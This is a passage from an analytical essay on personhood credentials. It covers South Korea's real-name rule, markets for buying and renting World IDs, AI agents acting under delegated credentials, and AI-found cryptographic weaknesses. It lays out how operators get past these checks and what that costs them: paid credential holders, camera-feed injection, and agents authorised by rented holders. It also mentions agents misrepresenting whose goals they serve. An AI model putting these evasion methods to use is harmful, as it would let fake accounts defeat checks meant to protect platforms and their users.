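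Losing an account is usually less serious than losing food. A person refused by a forum can join another or do something else while waiting a month for an appeal, but a household without grain cannot wait that long. The same failure rate in identity checks may therefore be acceptable for keeping spam off a forum but unacceptable at a ration shop.

The comparison changes when people earn their living through an account, as online sellers and delivery drivers do, or need one to apply for a job or a benefit. It also changes if many services accept only one issuer, because a single refusal shuts a person out of all of them. Private companies also owe users less than states owe citizens. Rebecca could invoke a right to health care, but few people have a legal right to a social media account.

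### Do the proposed remedies work?

Defenders of personhood credentials propose having several issuers, options that don't require a phone, and an appeals process. Many critics would add a right to use the service without the credential. Each of these measures helps some people who fail a check more than others.

| Remedy | Never enrolled | Not recognised | Lost access after a change | Main cost |
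|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several issuers | Helps those who meet another issuer's conditions | Helps | Helps, but the old account may stay lost | More accounts per person |
| Offline route | Helps if staff accept other evidence | Helps | Helps | Staff, and an opening for fraud |
| Appeal | Helps only if people can appeal a refusal to enrol them | Helps | Helps | Time, and more personal data |
| Right to go without | Helps | Helps | Helps | The service can't enforce a strict limit |

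Having several issuers helps most when their failures are unrelated. If two issuers each shut out 1% of 100 million people at random, only 10,000 people would be unable to use either. But people who lack one document often lack others too. If half of the people the first issuer refuses also lack the documents the second requires, 500,000 people remain shut out. A second issuer that also requires a passport therefore adds little. A passport office and a pseudonym party would together cover more people, because the party requires attendance on the day but no documents.

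Andhra Pradesh provides the strongest evidence for an offline route. Everyone without a card could still be paid through a paper list, and leakage fell by 41%. The exception must have limited that reduction, which occurred entirely among people with cards. But a government will shut people out if it withholds all payments until nobody needs the exception, or if it ends the exception too early. A website could similarly let people without a credential in more slowly or with fewer features, so that an operator with 10,000 accounts gains little from this route.

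Appeals are cheaper than companies may suggest. If a million users appeal and each case takes a member of staff fifteen minutes, the work takes 250,000 hours, or about 156 full-time jobs for a year. A platform with 100 million users can afford that. Evidence is a harder problem, because some people have no documents to support an appeal. Okye, for example, could not prove his age because nobody had recorded his birth. Appeals can also create new risks. The identity documents stolen in the Discord case came from users contesting decisions about their age.

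An appeal also has to suit what the person stands to lose. Uganda charged $14 and required a trip to a district office, so many people who needed an appeal could not make one. For food or medicine, staff should provide the benefit first and check identity afterwards, because wrongly issuing a bag of grain does much less harm than making someone miss a month of meals. A forum can reasonably check identity before granting access.

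A right to use a service without the credential protects people who fail the identity check for any reason, as well as those who refuse it on principle. The EU's wallet law contains such a right, and the 1974 US rule on Social Security numbers contains a narrower one. The right's value depends on how easy the alternative is to use. If the alternative is an office that takes applications only two days a week, as the office where Nubians applied for identity cards in Kibra did, most people will treat the credential as compulsory. Votes and equal payments to every person need some check against counting people twice, so in those cases people can only have a right to pass the check in another way.

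Operators can also find out whom a check would shut out before they enforce it. A platform could run the check for six months without refusing anyone, then contact a sample of the users who failed to learn how many were honest and why they failed. Andhra Pradesh did something similar when it waited for 40% of a village to get cards. Before Jharkhand made a linked number a condition of getting food, its officials could have learned from their own machines that many households had none.

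## Whether personhood checks keep AI agents and fake accounts out

A platform that requires a credential harms the honest people it shuts out without any benefit if fake accounts get in anyway. Courts have reasoned this way about identity checks. Jamaica's judges struck down compulsory enrolment partly because the government had not shown that fraud was widespread. Few large services require proof of personhood yet, so the nearest precedent is South Korea, where from 2007 to 2012 people had to prove their identity before posting on the country's biggest websites.

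### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korean legislators blamed anonymity for a series of online attacks around 2005. Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* describes one in which a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway, a witness posted pictures of her, and strangers identified her within days.

The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2012) describes how the resulting law worked. It first covered portals and video or blogging platforms with at least 300,000 visitors a day, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. Before posting, users typically gave their name and resident registration number, which the state assigns to each citizen, and a credit agency confirmed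 that the two matched. They could then post under a nickname. The site had to keep the identity record until six months after the post came down, or indefinitely if it never did.

Measurements of the law's effect on abuse differ. According to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), the regulator found that malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and only 0.9 percentage points less a year later. Cho and Kim found a larger change on one portal's political forum, where people wrote under nicknames. The share of posts containing any of 34 swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after it, whereas in the same period of 2006 it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. The drop lasted, with the share falling from 5.58% in the six months before the law to 3.26% in the six months after it. The share hardly changed on a newspaper forum that already displayed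 real names.

The two results are compatible because swearing on one forum is a much narrower measure than malicious comments across the web. Cho and Kim's paper is also inconsistent about who changed. According to its abstract, frequent posters improved, but in its analysis of individuals, the improvement was among people who had posted only once.

Most large sites had already checked registration numbers at sign-up, so the law gave them little new information about their users. If it changed behaviour on the nickname forum, it probably did so by reminding people that someone could trace them. The Korean legislators wanted this effect, which the German judges had feared in 1983. Cho and Kim found no fall in the number of participants, though people posted less in the first two months.

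### The leak and the ruling

In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. Associated Press' *SKorea* (2011) reported that they had stolen the data of about 35 million people, in a country of some 50 million. The Korea Times reported instead that the two sites had 35 million users in total and that the company did not yet know how many were affected. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and registration numbers, which the company had encoded.

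The real-name rule required the largest sites to keep identity records, though Korean companies also held such numbers for other reasons. Within weeks the government was planning to abolish the rule, according to Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users*. Companies that collect identity documents still run the same risk. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) reports a breach allegedly traced to the scanning company IDScan.net.

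The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It accepted that the aim was legitimate and that identity checks could serve it, but found less intrusive ways to achieve it. Police could trace abusers through network addresses, sites could remove or block illegal posts, and victims could sue. Identity checks also had the same weakness as network addresses, because an abuser could use someone else's name and number.

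The court then weighed the benefit against the harm. The regulator's own research showed no significant fall in abuse, and Korean users could move to foreign sites. Global Voices reports that when YouTube switched off uploads and comments for South Korea rather than comply, people changed their country setting. Meanwhile, the rule deterred lawful posts, exposed everyone's data to leaks and police requests, and kept foreigners without a registration number from posting.

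Since then, the court has struck down a similar rule for news sites, in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). But Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that it has upheld identity checks on the message boards of public institutions.

A personhood credential would avoid some of these objections. The website would hold no names for hackers to steal or police to demand, and the credential would count people, which the Korean rule did not try to do. The Korean figures are therefore weak evidence of whether a credential would reduce fake accounts. To answer the court's questions, a government that required credentials would still have to show a measurable benefit, explain why milder methods were not enough, and deal with people who borrow someone else's proof or move to a foreign site.

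### Buying, renting and stealing credentials

Anyone who knew a Korean's name and registration number could pass as that person. A personhood credential is harder for someone else to use, because they need the secret on the holder's phone. But the holder can sell the secret, rent it out, or keep it and approve whatever an operator pays them to approve. A thief can also take the secret, but the owner then has a reason to cancel the credential, while a paid holder has a reason to keep quiet.

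Idena, a cryptocurrency that used puzzles to admit people, discouraged the outright sale of accounts by locking a fifth of everything an account earned. Anyone with the account's key could withdraw that money, but doing so destroyed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could take the buyer's payment and then empty the account, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

Operators hired people instead. Ohlhaver and colleagues quote one who claimed to have found more than 500 people to solve the puzzles for pay in local currency. Another, in Indonesia, posed as an ordinary user when he wrote to the developers asking for improvements to the app, and later turned out to run over 1,400 paid accounts. Some participants used altered software that hid their own keys from them.

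People were selling World IDs before the project launched its token. In 2023 the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that people in China, where World did not operate, were buying verified identities from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30, according to Gizmodo. World told The Block that it knew of "a few hundred instances" and explained that people had been paid to visit an Orb and have the new World ID sent to someone else's app. The buyer wanted only the credential, so no iris data had to be transferred.

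The evidence of a current market in verified accounts is weaker. Basu (2026), in *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*, reports that the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT accused World in April of creating a black market in them. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* reports that he shared a screenshot of accounts offered from $0.50 each. A screenshot does not show whether the accounts worked, how many people bought them, or whether an Orb had verified them.

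There is also an established market for identity documents that can be used to pass document checks. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap full identity packs undermine biometric security* describes a survey of 25 dark web markets and forums, where a scan of an identity document with a matching selfie cost as little as $30. Some buyers get past live video checks with software that feeds false images to a phone's camera.

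World's main defence against resale is face authentication, which checks that the person using a World ID is the one the Orb scanned. World DAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale* lets each service decide whether to use it. The check would stop the people who bought credentials in 2023, because their faces would not match, but not an operator who keeps paying the original holder to look into the camera on request. That operator would have to reach the holder for every check, though, which costs more than buying a credential once.

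### What 10,000 rented credentials would cost

Suppose a credential rents for $5 a month. This assumed price lies between the $0.50 and $30 asked in the markets for World IDs, and it equals about seven hours' pay at the median wage Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated for Indonesia. An operator who wants 10,000 accounts would pay $50,000 for the first month, but could get past CAPTCHAs 10,000 times for $50 or less.

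| Price per credential | 10,000 accounts, one per credential | 10,000 accounts, three per credential | 4,001 votes on the bus route |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $5,000 | $1,667 | $2,001 |
| $5 | $50,000 | $16,670 | $20,005 |
| $30 | $300,000 | $100,020 | $120,030 |

The price deters an operator only if an account costs more than it brings in. A spam account that earns ten cents before the site bans it loses money at every price in the table. If the operator can resell a free trial for $10, 10,000 accounts make a $50,000 profit at $5 each but lose money at $30. A company that stands to gain $100,000 from the new bus route could easily afford the votes at $5 each.

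The real cost may be lower, because the same credential works at many services. An operator who rents Ben's credential for a month can use it to open accounts at twenty sites, which works out to 25 cents an account. Because the credential is unlinkable, Ben has a different pseudonym at each site, so a site that discovers the fraud and bans his account cannot tell the others which accounts are his.

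Frequent checks would push the cost back up. If a forum asks for proof only at sign-up, an operator needs each credential for a few minutes and might pay much less than the price of renting it for a month. If the forum asks every week and compares faces, the operator must keep 10,000 people available, but the forum also scans every honest user's face each week.

The price also depends on what holders risk. Someone who never visits the forum loses nothing by renting out their one account there. They would be more reluctant to hand over the secret if it also opened their bank account. A credential becomes harder to rent as people rely on it for more things, but losing it or being refused one also becomes more serious. A careful holder could still rent out the forum account by keeping the phone and approving only the operator's requests for the forum.

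Recruiting enough people gets harder with scale. An operator who needs 10,000 credentials has to persuade about one in 1,800 of World's users. An operator who needs a million has to persuade one in 18, which would probably attract attention and drive up the price.

### When the holder sends an AI agent

Ana can let a machine use her credential without renting it out, by giving it to an AI agent that shops, books or posts for her. On 17 March 2026, World launched AgentKit, a set of software tools that connects AI agents to a World ID. In its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*, World argues that websites block automated visitors to keep out malicious bots, and so also turn away assistants trying to book a restaurant table. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reports that in June World extended the tools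 to individuals who want to delegate tasks.

Suppose a theatre sells at most four tickets per person. Ana links her agent to her World ID, and the agent proves at checkout that a verified person is behind it. The theatre's site counts the purchase against Ana's limit, so if she runs 100 agents, they share the same four tickets. AgentKit also builds on x402, a system developed by Coinbase that lets agents pay for what they use. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer argues that payment alone cannot distribute scarce goods fairly, because agents that can pay could buy up all the tickets.

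This is a sensible way to ration tickets, but the proof then shows only that the agent acts for a person, not that a person is typing. By itself, it does not show that Ana read the agent's message or would agree with it. That may not matter for a vote on the bus route, as long as the agent casts the vote she chose. It matters a great deal on a dating site or a forum where people expect to talk to one another, and the credential cannot assure them that they are.

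Delegation also makes renting harder to detect. If services accept agents that act for verified people, an operator can pay 10,000 people to authorise his agents, and each site will receive 10,000 delegations that look legitimate. Adler and colleagues hope credentials will reduce several problems, including agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve. But proof that someone authorised an agent does not show whether it is working for that person or for someone who paid them.

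*Position*, a 2025 conference paper on delegation to AI agents, argues that people need ways to delegate authority explicitly and that agents should be identifiable as AI. A signed delegation could, for example, let an agent buy two theatre tickets for up to $80 before Friday, and the theatre could refuse anything outside those terms. A label would also let a forum exclude agents or mark their posts. But a credential holder who wants to pass off a machine's posts as their own can paste in the text without a label.

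World presents both delegation and the check itself as protection against manipulation. In its March 2026 paper, discussed in Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*, World warns that without proof of personhood, influence will go to those who use bots, coordinated networks or purchased accounts. Proof of personhood makes such accounts more expensive, but it also creates a credential that people with money can buy.

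### Whether AI can break the credential itself

Renting credentials still requires a real person for each one, but a flaw in the cryptography could remove that requirement. Adler and colleagues assume that AI cannot pass as a person offline or defeat the best cryptography. They support the second assumption by noting that, as of 2024, no human or AI knew an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems. AI has since made some cryptographic schemes much easier to attack.

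In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models, working with a researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength, in 60 hours with about $100,000 in usage costs. Each extra bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64 would make an infeasible calculation possible for a large organisation.

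Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) describes attacks on this older form of RSA that AI agents found with guidance from human experts. One of the attacks bypasses older protections on signatures. Some passport chips use a secret key to prove they are not copies, and passport standards have allowed that key to be 1024 bits long, so a personhood issuer that accepts old passports has a reason to check which keys they contain.

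These results do not show that AI can forge a personhood credential. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and experts already considered 1024-bit RSA too weak for new systems. AI can also make cryptography more trustworthy by finding flaws before anyone relies on a scheme. It can also reduce doubts about existing schemes. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* traced the unexplained numbers behind widely used American signature standards to an ordinary random number generator, which makes a backdoor much less plausible.

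But the premise is less secure than it was in 2024. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings and had told the government about weaknesses that they believe pose no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether those weaknesses affect the signatures or proofs that a credential would use.

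The damage from a break would depend on which part failed. Someone who could forge the issuer's signature could create credentials for people who do not exist, and the 10,000 accounts would cost almost nothing. If the design has no public registry, as in Kalos and Bernstein's draft, nobody could spot the forgeries by counting entries. The issuer could move everyone to a stronger scheme, and services could ask all users for new proofs. But a flaw in the function that produces pseudonyms might let someone link the ones that services have already stored, and new cryptography could not undo that.

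AI systems still cannot pass as human applicants when an issuer requires people to appear in person, and the Orb checks for a living eye. An issuer that accepts a selfie or a photographed document over the internet does not have this protection. Even where the check is in person, an operator who can pay someone $30 to appear does not need an AI that can do so.

### What a leaky credential still limits

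Before language models, anyone running thousands of convincing accounts needed people to write the posts, and Adler and colleagues point out that this need for human labour limited such attacks. AI has removed most of that need. A personhood credential requires human labour again, but only for enrolment and any later checks, because AI still writes the posts.

The cost grows when a site bans accounts. Suppose the operator keeps 10,000 accounts on the forum for ten weeks, and moderators ban 2,000 of them at the end of each week. He has to replace the banned accounts after each of the first nine weeks, so he needs 28,000 credentials, which cost $140,000 at $5 each. Without a limit per person, he could replace the banned accounts for a few dollars. This difference in cost depends on moderators finding the fakes, which the credential does not help them do, and on the issuer not giving banned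 people new pseudonyms.

Each account also needs a limit on what it can do. If the forum allows unlimited posts, one rented credential and an AI model could fill it with thousands of messages a day. If it allows each account ten posts a day, 10,000 rented accounts can produce at most 100,000 posts a day. These limits apply to honest people and agents alike, so they work even when the forum cannot tell them apart.

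The cap on scale therefore helps most when an attacker needs many accounts. A ticket seller with 100,000 customers can tolerate a few hundred rented credentials, and a program that pays every resident equally would lose little to them. The cap protects small targets much less. At $5 each, 100 rented accounts cost $500, enough to give a restaurant 100 bad reviews or fill the replies to a local politician. A court applying the Korean test would have good reason to accept a mandatory check for ticket sales or universal payments, but to doubt that one is necessary for reviews or replies.
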